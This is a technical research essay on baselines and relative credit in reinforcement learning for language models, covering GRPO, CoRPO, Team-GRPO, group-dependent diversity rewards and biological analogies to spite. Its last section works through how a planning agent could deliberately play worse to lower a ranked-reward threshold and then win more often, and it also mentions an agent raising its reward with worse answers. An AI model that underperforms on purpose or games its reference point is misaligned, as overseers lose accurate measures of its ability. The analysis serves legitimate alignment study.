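Turner and Einhorn's own explanation was that the advantage can oscillate forever. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with "wedding" for a reward of 1 or "party" for a reward of 0.5, and its estimate of its usual reward is always the last reward it received. Each time it switches from "party" back to "wedding", the advantage is +0.5, so the logit for "wedding" grows without limit.

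Oliver Sourbut disagreed in comments collected in *All of Oliver Sourbut's Comments + Replies*. He argued that only the estimate of the advantage oscillates, not the advantage itself, because the estimate's learning rate stays constant. He did not think this oscillation causes mode collapse, which he attributed more to exploration, meaning how an agent comes to try options it currently estimates to be worse. Turner replied that ACTDE converges even with a constant learning rate, and that the oscillation did cause the collapse in his example.

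The pizza and cookies trace supports Sourbut's point about oscillation. Its baseline is exact and rises steadily, yet the policy still approaches 100% cookies, so a better estimate of the usual reward wouldn't stop the collapse.

Exploration and the learning rate explain why an agent can settle on the wrong option. *Small steps no more* reports a simulation with four actions in which all ten runs found the best one at learning rates of 1 and 10, but three of ten were still stuck after a million steps at a rate of 1,000. The baseline can also have this effect. Chung and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which the baseline that minimizes noise can lead natural policy gradient to settle permanently on a worse action. That baseline can fall below the second-best reward, so picking the second-best action makes the agent more likely to pick it again. Turner and Einhorn similarly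 worry that an agent might never discover that "a party at Chuck-E-Cheese" has a reward of 2, because training penalizes "party" for getting less reward than "wedding".

When the agent has tried both options often, it ends up choosing cookies almost every time because it is trained to maximize expected reward, not because of anything described above. Korbak and colleagues point out that even if an agent explored perfectly, by sampling every output equally often, the policy with the highest expected reward would still put all its probability on the best output.

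Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make the same diagnosis and add a formula for the speed. Under exact gradients, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a rate of

p₁ · A₁ − p₂ · A₂

For pizza and cookies, this rate is 2q(1 − q). They describe the ratio as growing exponentially, but that would require a constant rate, and this one shrinks as q approaches one. They also argue that equal rewards don't prevent collapse. That can't be right if every option has the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero. Collapse can happen if there is also a worse option, because the more probable of the tied options is then reinforced more.

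Sinha and colleagues' experiments fit this second case. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, a policy trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even though the training included a bonus for varied behavior. When they divided each outcome's reward by its probability, the policy recovered all the regions. This method makes the policy choose outcomes in proportion to their rewards, so it would end up choosing pizza 48% of the time and cookies 52%. Adding 1,000 to both rewards would make the split almost exactly even, so this learning signal, unlike the advantage or ACTDE, depends on the absolute level of reward.

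Whether collapse is a fault depends on what reward is for. Sourbut objected that an agent should nearly always take the option it knows is best, and asked whether anyone would want to keep sometimes choosing a slap in the face because ice cream was only somewhat more rewarding. Another commenter imagined a warehouse robot that gets 0.1 for shelving a box and −10 for potentially injuring a coworker. If the robot learned with ACTDE's fast estimates and started out equally likely to take either action, it would end up choosing the dangerous one about once in 24,000 choices.

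Turner replied to Sourbut that reward doesn't indicate to the agent which option is best, and that an agent can learn to reason correctly without endless reinforcement of the same line of reasoning.

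## Graded answers where the least bad failure is reinforced

In the bandit examples, the option that training favored was a good one. But language models often get prompts for which all their answers are wrong. If the grader scores some wrong answers higher than others, relative credit reinforces the least bad of them.

### How a wrong answer earns positive credit

Suppose a grader scores answers from −2 to 1 and gives every wrong answer a score below zero. A model's four attempts at a hard problem score −2, −2, −2 and −1. The group mean is −1.75, so the three worst answers each get a credit of −0.25 and the last gets +0.75. Training makes the last answer more probable even though it is wrong.

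GRPO's division by the standard deviation also hides how bad this group is. The standard deviation of these scores is 0.43, so the credits become −0.58 and +1.73. Three failures and a success would get the same credits under pass/fail scoring. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that a correct answer's credit under pass/fail scoring is the square root of the number of wrong answers per correct one, which here is √3, or about 1.73.

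A failed attempt gets positive credit whenever it scores above its group's mean. This is most likely early in training and on hard prompts, where most attempts fail. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined a batch from early in GRPO training and found that 18% of the attempts were failures with positive credit. In one example, an attempt scoring −1 gets +0.125 because its group averages −1.125. This can happen even when the group includes a correct answer, since one score of 1, four of −1 and three of −2 average −1.125.

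Pass/fail scoring never reinforces a failure, because every failure gets the lowest possible score, which can't be above the mean. But a group in which every attempt fails teaches the model nothing. If each attempt passes with probability p, the chance that all G attempts in a group get the same score is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). With eight attempts and a 5% pass rate, this wastes 66% of groups. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition math with pass/fail scores. About 70% of the steps had zero reward and zero loss, and Verma had drafted the order to stop the run before noticing that the model was learning from the other steps.

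*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's performance, measured at different points in training. The correlation doesn't show how much these wasted groups of attempts hurt training, because a weaker model would fail more problems outright even if they did no harm. Still, the waste is a good reason to want graded scores, which usually differ even when every answer is wrong.

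### A floor under the baseline

Garg and colleagues' method, Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), changes only the baseline:

b = max(R_min, group mean)

R_min is the lowest score that counts as correct. With R_min set to 0, the four attempts above get credits of −2, −2, −2 and −1. Training pushes down the probability of all four, but half as strongly for the mildest failure as for the others.

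While the group mean is below the threshold, CoRPO compares every attempt with the threshold, so no wrong answer can get positive credit. Once the mean rises above the threshold, CoRPO compares attempts with the mean, as GRPO does, so a correct answer that scores below the mean gets negative credit. If four correct answers score 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, the mean is 0.75 and the two weaker ones get −0.25 each.

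Some fixes for all-wrong groups lack this guarantee. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary attempt with the highest possible score to each group before computing the mean. When attempts are scored pass/fail and all of them fail, this gives every attempt negative credit. But with the graded scores above and a top score of 1, the mean becomes −1.2, and the attempt that scored −1 still gets +0.2.

*GOPO* (2026) does the opposite of CoRPO and discards everything except each attempt's rank within its group. Scores of −2, −2, −2 and −1 get the same credits as −2, −2, −2 and 1. GOPO is meant for learned reward models, which developers fit to human comparisons between pairs of answers, so a score of zero has no particular meaning. A floor makes sense only if some score separates right answers from wrong ones. In tests without checkable answers, GOPO improved faster than GRPO.

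### Why crediting the least bad failure raises expected reward

In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) defend positive credit for failures. Their method trains a model to write a short chain of reasoning before it predicts the next token of ordinary text. The reward is the log-probability the model gives the actual next token after reasoning, minus the log-probability given by a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't reason. A negative reward means the reasoning made the prediction worse.

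In their illustration, a model is equally likely to choose any of four chains of reasoning, all with negative rewards. Each chain's credit is 4/3 times the difference between its reward and the group mean. The factor of 4/3 undoes the shrinkage that the group mean causes. The update multiplies each probability by exp(0.5 × credit), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The table adds a column for a floor of zero, using the same multiplier.

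| Reward | Credit with the group mean as baseline | Credit with a floor of zero | Probability before | Probability after, with either baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −0.33 | −1.07 | 25% | 21.0% |
| −0.60 | −0.07 | −0.80 | 25% | 24.0% |
| −0.50 | +0.07 | −0.67 | 25% | 25.7% |
| −0.30 | +0.33 | −0.40 | 25% | 29.3% |

The expected reward rises from −0.550 to −0.528 because the least harmful chain gains probability from the worst ones. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that, with small steps, the expected reward improves at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards, which is never negative. In later rounds of their illustration, the least harmful chain's reward rises to −0.10 and then to +0.05. They chose those numbers by hand, so the example shows how a milder failure could become a success but isn't evidence that it will.

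The floor changes every credit in the table but not the new probabilities, because the four chains are the only options and lowering all of them by the same factor has no effect. A language model has countless answers it did not sample, so when CoRPO lowers all four sampled answers, it raises the others, whereas GRPO mostly moves probability among the four.

Averaged over many groups, even this difference nearly disappears, so CoRPO's absolute standard affects the credit for each attempt but has almost no effect on the average update. If the group mean is always below the threshold, the baseline is constant and the proof that baselines cancel applies exactly. If the mean is sometimes above the threshold, the baseline cancels only approximately, but raising an attempt's score by one point raises the baseline by at most 1/G. An answer that scores −1 therefore still gets more credit on average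 than one that scores −2.

A developer who doesn't want to favor milder failures would have to change the scores. Verma did something like this with a search agent. Its reward was a graded score for the answer plus bonuses, such as one for citing its sources. The reward held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then multiplied the bonuses by a factor that is zero for a completely wrong answer and grows with correctness. Verma reports that this stopped the agent from raising its reward by giving worse answers.

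Hatamizadeh and colleagues' guarantee concerns expected reward as the grader scores it, so it is only as good as the scores. It also doesn't cover how long the model will take to find something better than a mild failure. If the model answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts, only 0.8% of groups of eight will contain a correct answer, and in the rest the mildest failure is the best answer available to reinforce.

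### The CoRPO experiment

Garg and colleagues trained verifiers, models that judge other models' answers, starting from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B. Each verifier saw a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, and rated each answer −2, −1, 1 or 2 according to how confident it was that the answer was right. The reward was 1 if the verifier rated the correct answer at least 3 points higher, and 0.5 if it rated it 1 or 2 points higher. The reward was −1 for a tie or for rating the incorrect answer 1 or 2 points higher, and −2 for rating it at least 3 points higher.

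They trained separate verifiers on coding and math, using either GRPO or CoRPO with a threshold of 0, and tested each on both subjects. The table gives the percentage of test items that each verifier got right at least once in 16 tries and its average accuracy over those tries.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO, right at least once | CoRPO, right at least once | GRPO, average | CoRPO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
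| Coding | Coding | 87.8 | 87.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Math | 88.8 | 90.1 | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Math | Math | 89.3 | 88.4 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Math | Coding | 83.4 | 83.9 | 47.0 | 47.2 |

GRPO did slightly better on the subject used for training, and CoRPO did slightly better on the other. The pattern is consistent, but the test sets had only 196 coding items and 157 math items, so the 1.3-point gain in the second row is about two items. In that row, CoRPO's clearest gain in average accuracy was on items of medium difficulty, where it scored 82.3% against GRPO's 78.2%. On the hardest items, where failures with positive credit should be most common, it scored 35.9% against 35.7%.

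Since the average update is nearly the same, most of the difference should come from the path of training. Early on, only about 30% of CoRPO's attempts had the group mean as their baseline, and punishment for failures outweighed credit for successes, while GRPO learned from both about equally. On hard coding items, the verifier trained with GRPO got 87.0% right at least once midway through training and 81.7% at the end, while the one trained with CoRPO rose from 75.6% to 80.9%. Garg and colleagues think GRPO concentrates too early on answers that are already probable, which would fit this pattern.

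### Near-misses as a habit or a goal

In the verifier task, a milder failure is a less confident mistake. If a verifier is right about which answer is better with probability q, a wide gap in its ratings earns 3q − 2 on average and a narrow gap earns 1.5q − 1, so the narrow gap is better when q is below two thirds. Training on these scores should teach the verifier to be cautious about hard pairs, which is a good habit. This caution also maximizes reward, so the verifier would learn it whatever the baseline. It would not learn to rate both answers equally, because a tie always scores −1 and a narrow guess does better on average.

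Near-misses are less useful in coding, where a program that uses a shortcut can pass many tests and one that needs only a small fix can fail most of them. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared pass/fail scoring with a score equal to the share of tests a program passes. They trained three models with GRPO, and one of them also with a leave-one-out baseline. The graded score sped up learning at first in their main comparison, but in all four comparisons the models trained on it ended up solving 1.7 to 2.3 percentage points fewer test problems within 16 tries than models trained on pass/fail scores.

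This deficit could come from a mild habit of writing programs that almost work. If so, the habit seems reversible. When Li and colleagues switched one model from graded to pass/fail scoring after a third of its training, it solved 57.8% of problems within 16 tries, compared with 57.6% with pass/fail scoring throughout and 55.6% with graded scoring throughout. The test set had 403 problems, so the two-point difference is about eight problems.

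As with the middle option in the three-action bandit, training starts to penalize near-misses as the model improves. An answer that scores −1 gets a credit of −1.5 once the other three attempts score 1. The model doesn't see the other attempts, so it can only learn which kinds of prompts call for a partial answer. An agent that wanted the highest possible score would also give partial answers only where it couldn't do better.

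An agent that only wanted to beat a remembered average of −2 would behave differently from one that wanted reward, because it would be satisfied with −1 even after it learned to score 1. Once its attempts were split evenly between 1 and −1, the group mean would be 0 and each −1 would get a credit of −1, so training would push it away from settling for −1. An agent that wanted to beat the average by as much as possible would again choose the same answers as one that wanted reward.

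Garg and colleagues' transfer results can't distinguish these goals. The results measure how accurately the verifiers rated answers on an unfamiliar subject, and a verifier would try to give the correct answer the higher rating whether its goal was to rate accurately, get a high reward or beat its group. The two training methods also became more alike over time, since by the end about 80% of CoRPO's attempts had the group mean as their baseline.

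## Rewards that depend on the other attempts in a group

In most of the cases so far, an attempt's reward depended only on that attempt, and the baseline made little or no difference to the average update. Some newer rewards also depend on the other attempts in the group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the group mean from such rewards changes what training maximizes. GRPO then reinforces an attempt for lowering the other attempts' rewards as well as for raising its own.

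### Why a reward would depend on the group

A grader that sees one answer at a time can't measure how varied a model's answers are. *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each answer partly by how common it is in its group. In the basic task, a model picks one item from a list. With four items, an even share is 0.25, so an item that half the group picked earns 1 − (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.75, and one that an eighth of the group picked earns 1.125. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) counts repeated genres, styles and tones in a similar way. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DARLING, a method that multiplies an answer's quality score by the share of other attempts that differ from it in meaning.

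Other rewards train a model to match a distribution, for example to give each answer to a survey as often as real people do. Models are often bad at this. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small model that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005 and asked it for a flip, and the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. No single flip is right or wrong, so the grader has to compare a group of flips with the target.

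Under such rewards, an attempt affects its own baseline. Suppose a model has to name a city and one attempt is "Paris". Any other "Paris" in the group is then less original and gets a lower reward, which lowers the group mean. The proof that baselines cancel therefore no longer applies. Anschel and colleagues argue that their update is unbiased because the reward formula doesn't contain the model's weights. That condition is necessary, but it doesn't stop the baseline from depending on the attempt.

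### The alpha identity

Let K be the number of attempts in a group. Two averages describe the effect of giving an answer y:

own(y) = the expected reward of an attempt that gives y

ext(y) = the expected total reward of the other K − 1 attempts when one attempt gives y

The name "ext" is short for externality, the economists' term for an effect on others.

Suppose the aim is to raise the average reward of the group. All the attempts come from the same policy, so making y more probable makes every attempt more likely to give it. When an attempt gives y, its expected reward is own(y) and the combined expected reward of the others is ext(y). The correct credit for y is therefore own(y) + ext(y).

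REINFORCE with a fixed baseline credits each attempt only with its own reward. The baseline cancels and leaves own(y).

The leave-one-out method subtracts the average reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward. When one attempt gives y, the expected value of that average is ext(y)/(K − 1), so the expected credit for y is own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1). Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, gives the same credit multiplied by 1 − 1/K.

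All of these have the same form:

credit(y) = own(y) + α · ext(y)

The value of α is +1 for the true gradient, 0 for REINFORCE and −1/(K − 1) for GRPO. Gao and colleagues call this the α-identity. With an ordinary reward, ext(y) is the same for every answer, so it cancels and the methods agree.

With two attempts, GRPO's α is −1, so an answer gets as much credit for lowering the other attempt's reward by one point as for raising its own by one point. With eight attempts, α is −1/7, so an answer must lower the others' total reward by seven points to get the same credit as raising its own by one. Gao and colleagues point out that a developer might want α = 1, to credit an answer for its whole effect on the group, or α = 0, to credit it only for its own reward. A developer who wants diversity has no reason to make α negative.

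GRPO maximizes an attempt's reward, R, minus the average reward of the others in its group, B. A goal of the form R − B is comparative. When rewards depend on the other attempts in the group, an attempt can affect B by changing the others' rewards.

If the grader instead gives the whole group one shared score, every attempt's score equals the group mean, so every attempt gets zero credit. Arabi and colleagues tried splitting each group into four subgroups and comparing their scores, but training this way didn't reduce the model's error.

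### Two equally good answers

Gao and colleagues illustrate the problem with two answers of quality 0.8 and a reward of

quality × (1 + 2d)

where d is 0 if the answers are the same and 1 if they are completely different. Two copies of one answer each earn 0.8. Two different answers each earn 2.4, so the grader strongly prefers variety. But in both cases each attempt's reward equals the group mean, so GRPO gives every attempt zero credit.

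If the two answers have qualities of 0.9 and 0.7, the better one gets a credit of +0.1 when d is 0 and +0.3 when d is 1, while the weaker one gets −0.1 and −0.3. The variety bonus therefore triples the penalty for being the weaker of two different answers. Raising the bonus makes GRPO concentrate on the better answer faster.

Larger groups help only up to a point. Take a simpler bonus that each attempt earns according to how much it differs from the others. An unusual answer earns the bonus itself and makes the other attempts more distinctive by the same total amount, so the true gradient counts the bonus twice. GRPO counts it 1 − 1/(K − 1) times. The share of the correct weight that survives is

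(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

This is 0 for two attempts, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight. It approaches 1/2 as the group grows but never reaches it, because GRPO approaches REINFORCE, which ignores the effect on other attempts.

### Crediting what an attempt adds

Gao and colleagues' correction, Team-GRPO, credits each attempt with the change it causes in the group's mean reward, multiplied by K. If R is the total reward of a set of attempts, scored as though that set were the whole group, the credit for attempt k is

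R(all attempts) − K/(K − 1) · R(all attempts except k)

The subtracted term doesn't depend on attempt k, so it cancels on average, like any proper baseline. This leaves the group's total reward, which includes attempt k's effect on the other attempts' rewards.

Suppose answer A has quality 1, answer B has quality 0.5, and each attempt also earns a bonus equal to the share of the other attempts that gave a different answer. If three attempts in a group of four give A and one gives B, each A earns 1 + 1/3 and the B earns 0.5 + 1, for a total of 5.5. Without the B, the other three would earn 1 each, so Team-GRPO credits the B with 5.5 − 4/3 × 3 = +1.5. Each A gets −0.5. GRPO gives the B only +0.125 and each A about −0.04.

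B's credit under GRPO combines a loss of 0.375 for its lower quality with a gain of 0.5 for being different. Under Team-GRPO, the loss is 0.5 and the gain is 2. Relative to quality, difference counts for a third as much in GRPO as in Team-GRPO, which matches the formula for four attempts.

With two attempts, removing one leaves a single answer with nothing to differ from. Team-GRPO then credits each attempt with the sum of both rewards, minus an estimate made without using that attempt. For the two answers of quality 0.8, the sum is 1.6 if they are alike and 4.8 if they differ. With an estimate of 3.2 in both cases, each attempt would receive −1.6 when the answers are alike and +1.6 when they differ.

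Team-GRPO needs no extra calls to a reward model when the reward compares attempts in pairs, but a judge that scores the whole set has to score K more sets per group. Team-GRPO's updates are also noisier, with 1.1 to 2.1 times the variance of the leave-one-out method for groups of four or more. An alternative is to keep GRPO and enlarge the bonus. If the bonus treats both members of a pair alike, multiplying it by 3 for groups of four or by 7/3 for groups of eight gives the right average update. No multiplier works for groups of two, and none works at any group size when quality multiplies the bonus, as in DARLING.

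### What the models learned

In their most controlled experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba with nine billion weights, to choose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Each attempt also earned the bonus described above for differing from the others in its group. The task was simple enough that they could calculate the share of attempts that should choose each option under each method, and compare these predictions with the model's exact probabilities after 500 steps. The last column of the table gives the average reward per attempt, calculated from the reward formula and the predicted shares.

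| Method | Attempts per group | Predicted share of each option (%) | Share after training (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| GRPO | 4 | 87.5, 12.5, 0, 0 | 87.8, 12.2, 0, 0 | 1.16 |
| GRPO | 8 | 79.2, 20.8, 0, 0 | 79.7, 20.3, 0, 0 | 1.23 |
| REINFORCE | 2 | 75, 25, 0, 0 | 75.8, 24.2, 0, 0 | 1.25 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 53.7, 28.7, 13.8, 3.7 | 54.1, 28.5, 13.6, 3.8 | 1.32 |

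All 12 runs for which Gao and colleagues had an exact formula came this close to it. GRPO with two attempts earns about a quarter less reward than Team-GRPO. Here, unlike in the pizza and cookies example, relative credit did not lead to the highest possible reward.

The second experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. The model had to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, and the grader rewarded it for reproducing that country's spread of answers. An attempt's reward was twice the share of real respondents who gave its answer, minus the share of the other attempts that gave it. With two attempts, the second part is equal for both, so it cancels out in GRPO's comparison and only the popularity of each answer matters. GRPO should therefore train the model to always give the most popular answer.

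As the theory predicts, the trained model nearly always gave the same answer to a given question. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of its samples agreed. Gao and colleagues measured error as the squared distance between the model's distribution and the real one, on 510 questions absent from training. The error was 0.197 before training, 0.491 after GRPO with two attempts, about 0.18 after GRPO with four or eight attempts, 0.131 after REINFORCE and 0.081 after Team-GRPO. The size of the errors also fits the theory, since the predicted and measured concentration on the favorite answer had a correlation of 0.995 across 13 configurations.

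The third experiment used open-ended prompts from NoveltyBench and is the closest to ordinary use. The benchmark draws ten answers to each prompt, counts the distinct ones, and adds up the quality of the new ones to get a utility score. The reward multiplied quality by a bonus for difference, as in DARLING. The table combines these results, averaged over three training runs, with the survey errors.

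| Training | Attempts per group | Survey error | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility | Quality of a single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.197 | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO | 2 | 0.491 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 0.081 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO | 8 | 0.179 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO | 8 | 0.077 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the model trained with GRPO on two attempts answered 23 in seven of ten samples, while the one trained with Team-GRPO gave six different primes. Taken individually, GRPO's answers were the best, which fits a method that responds only to quality. A larger bonus for difference made GRPO's answers more alike, as the example with qualities of 0.9 and 0.7 suggests. GRPO had also moved the model further from its starting point, but Team-GRPO still did better when Gao and colleagues compared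 models that had moved equally far.

These failures are worst in small groups, and published methods with larger groups often do better. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with groups of eight attempts. It gave 5.28 distinct answers out of ten before training, 2.08 after GRPO that rewarded only quality, and 5.49 after DARLING, which adds a bonus based on a yes-or-no judgment of whether two answers differ. Gao and colleagues calculate that with eight attempts GRPO reaches 93% of the best possible objective for a bonus of that kind, but only 70% when the measure of difference is continuous, as it is in their own experiment.

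Anschel and colleagues' method also worked. When asked 500 times for an item of one kind, such as a city or a food, a 32-billion-parameter model named 24 different items on average before training and 147 after. In the list task they trained on, all valid items are equally good, so even a weakened push toward variety spreads the answers uniformly.

Larger groups don't always help, though. When the reward multiplies correctness by the number of different strategies in the group, GRPO converges to a single correct strategy. As a result, it reaches 67% of Team-GRPO's objective value with two attempts per group, but only 44% with eight.

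### Spite in small populations

The same arithmetic appeared earlier in biology. Standard evolutionary game theory assumes a population so large that an individual can't noticeably change the average it competes with. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) drops that assumption and finds that selection in a finite population favors "spiteful" behavior, which lowers competitors' payoffs as well as raising the individual's own. The effect grows as the population shrinks. Gao and colleagues equate GRPO's tournament with this kind of selection, treating the group of attempts as the population.

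In a public goods game, a player can lose by such behavior and still end up ahead of the others. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (Chalub and Souza, 2025) describes players who may each put one unit into a pot, which is then multiplied and split equally among everyone. With four players and a multiplier of six, each player gains 5 units if all contribute. If one holds back, it gains 4.5 and the others gain 3.5. That player gets half a unit less than if it had contributed, but one unit more than everyone else, so holding back spreads under selection that copies the most successful player. GRPO would give the player who held back a credit of +0.75 and the contributors −0.25.

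The same thing can happen among firms. *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989) argues that a company with market power can outlast its rivals by giving up some profit if they lose more as a result.

The match is especially close with two attempts. In *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, Morgan and Steiglitz (2003) modeled selection in which an individual's success depends on how it does against its current partner, not on its standing in the population. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) gives a strategy's growth rate in their model as its own payoff minus its partner's. Morgan and Steiglitz also quantified the "degree of spite" as a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the partner's payoff before the subtraction, and GRPO with two attempts has a degree of 1.

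Not all biologists call this "spite". In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) examined models in which animals in a population of N harm others indiscriminately. Some earlier work had attributed the harm to an individual's genetic relatedness to the others, which is −1/(N − 1) when measured against the whole population. GRPO's α has the same value. Patel and colleagues show that the harm benefits the individual that causes it by reducing the competition it faces, so they classify it as selfish.

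Neither label describes a motive. An animal that holds a larger territory than it needs may simply have inherited a tendency to claim a lot of land, and selection would favor that tendency whether or not the animal mentally represented its rivals.

### Whether the model learns to compete

In the four-option experiment, the choices of the agent trained with GRPO look comparative. After training in groups of two, both attempts give the best option and earn 1 each. If one gave the second-best option instead, it would earn 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and the other would earn 2. Sticking to the best option therefore lowers an attempt's own reward by half a point and the other's by a full point, a trade that an agent with a comparative goal would accept. Training reinforces this behavior, because an attempt that switched would get a credit of −0.25.

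This is also the first case in which relative credit works against an agent with an absolute goal for reward. A model that understood the bonus and wanted to maximize the reward for its own attempt would sometimes give the second-best option, and GRPO would train it not to. Mallen's zero-sum reward-seekers, which want to outscore the other attempts, would do well.

A model that has learned only to give the best option would do as well as one that tries to beat the other attempts in its group, so the updates can't favor either motive. Gao and colleagues show that with two attempts and a bonus that treats both alike, GRPO computes exactly the same credits as it would with no bonus. Their runs with the bonus set to 0, 1 and 5 all ended at 100% for the best option. A model in such a tournament therefore gets the same training as one rewarded for quality alone, and ordinary training could have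 given it any goal it picks up.

A related equivalence holds for larger groups. For this kind of bonus, GRPO's credits in every group are a fixed multiple of those Team-GRPO would give with a smaller bonus, one third the size for groups of four attempts and three sevenths for groups of eight. Training that looks like a contest among attempts therefore gives the same credits, up to a constant factor, as cooperative training with less emphasis on variety.

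The equivalence fails when quality multiplies the bonus, as in the NoveltyBench experiment. With more than two attempts, GRPO's average update is then not the gradient of any objective, so no shared reward could produce it. If competition in the update affects a model's goals, the effect is more likely to appear in this case. Gao and colleagues measured the answers but did not examine the model's internal representations or test whether it was aware of competing.

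The collapse onto one answer isn't a sign of rivalry either. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a policy with GRPO and ordinary pass/fail rewards on a problem with three equally correct answers. The policy collapsed onto one of them even when all three started with equal probability, because one answer was sampled more often by chance and each extra sample reinforced it further.

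Training can deliberately make attempts compete and still teach the model only to write better answers. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) trains models to write long answers by comparing attempts at the same query with each other. When the reward is an attempt's win rate within its group, the total is fixed, so the average reward can't rise even if the answers improve, and all the learning comes from the comparison. Since an attempt can win only by being better than the others, Gao and colleagues regard such rewards as harmless on their own.

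During a training attempt, the model can't see the other answers in the group. The survey prompt asked it to imagine being a randomly selected adult in some country and to reply with a letter, which gives it no reason to think about other attempts. On Turner's account of reinforcement, training can strengthen a thought only if it occurs during an attempt. A capable model that had read about GRPO might think about the other attempts anyway, and a group-dependent reward would then reinforce those thoughts whenever they led to a better score relative to the group.

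One could test this by training two copies of a model on the same prompts with the same quality-weighted reward, one with GRPO and one with Team-GRPO, in groups of four or more. Both copies would then face an explicit choice between more reward for themselves and a lower reward for another attempt, as in the example of 1.5 against 1. If the GRPO copy gave up reward to lower the other attempt's reward more often than the Team-GRPO copy did, on tasks unlike those in training, that would be evidence of a comparative goal. Nobody has reported such an experiment. The results above also don't cover attempts that can interfere with one another directly, since each attempt could affect the others only through the grader's formula.

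## Agents that can change the standard they are judged by

An agent with a comparative goal behaves differently from a reward-seeker once it can lower the reference point it is judged against. Under group-dependent rewards, attempts could lower it only indirectly. An agent might also lower it directly, by keeping its own past record low or by interfering with other attempts.

### Beating one's own record

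In *Ranked Reward*, Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to beat its own recent scores. The agent packs a set of items into the smallest bin it can. Its raw score is the size of an ideal bin divided by the size of the bin it used, so a perfect packing scores 1. The training program sets a threshold at a percentile of the last 250 scores, such as the 75th. A score above the threshold earns a reward of +1, and a score below it earns −1. A tie earns +1 or −1 at random, because an agent that always won ties could collect rewards without improving. A perfect score always earns +1.

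The aim was to give a one-player puzzle the benefits of self-play, in which a chess or Go program learns by playing an opponent of its own strength. With the threshold at the 75th percentile, the agent wins about a quarter of its games at any skill level short of perfection.

Unlike subtracting a baseline, ranking changes the reward itself, since a narrow win and a huge one earn the same. It also affects how the agent chooses its moves, because the agent explores possible sequences of moves with a tree search, guided by a neural network that predicts whether a position will end in +1 or −1. Within a game, the agent therefore picks the moves that seem most likely to beat its record.

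On the ten-item problems used for training, the agents learned faster and scored higher with ranked rewards than with raw scores, and the 75th percentile worked best. Laterre and colleagues suggest that raw scores barely separate a perfect packing (1.00) from the next best (0.96), whereas ranking can make the first a sure win and the second a coin flip. When they tested the trained networks without the search, the benefit was uneven. On three-dimensional problems with ten items, networks trained on ranked rewards averaged 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.81 for raw scores. On two-dimensional problems, the 75th-percentile network did slightly worse than the raw-score network at every size tested. The record of past scores also mixes easy and hard problems, so a good packing of awkward items can count as a loss. GRPO avoids this by comparing attempts at the same prompt.

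Suppose an agent can currently score at most 0.9 and has scored 0.9 in each of its last 250 games, so the threshold is 0.9. If the agent cares only about the current game, it gains nothing by trying to change its record. Scoring 0.8 would earn −1, scoring 0.9 again would earn zero on average, and learning to score 0.92 would earn +1, so the agent tries to pack better.

An agent that plans across games could gain by deliberately playing worse. If it scores 0.8, it loses 187 games in a row before the threshold drops to 0.8. After that, a score of 0.9 wins and 0.8 ties, and the threshold stays at 0.8 as long as no more than 62 of the last 250 scores are 0.9. The agent can win 62 games in every 250 and tie the rest, for an average reward of about +0.25, while steady play at 0.9 averages zero. It makes up its initial losses after about 940 games. An agent that can pack perfectly has no reason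 to do this, because it already wins every game.

Holding back helps the agent here because the reward counts wins and ignores margins. It would not help an agent that maximizes its total margin over the running average from the earlier example. If that agent scores 0 once, it falls 10 short, and the average drops from 10 to 9. When it goes back to scoring 10, it beats the average by 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. These gains add up to 10 only if it plays forever, so it never comes out ahead, however far it plans. An agent that only counted wins would lose once and then win every game, because the average would climb back toward 10 without reaching it.

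### When a sacrifice now pays off later

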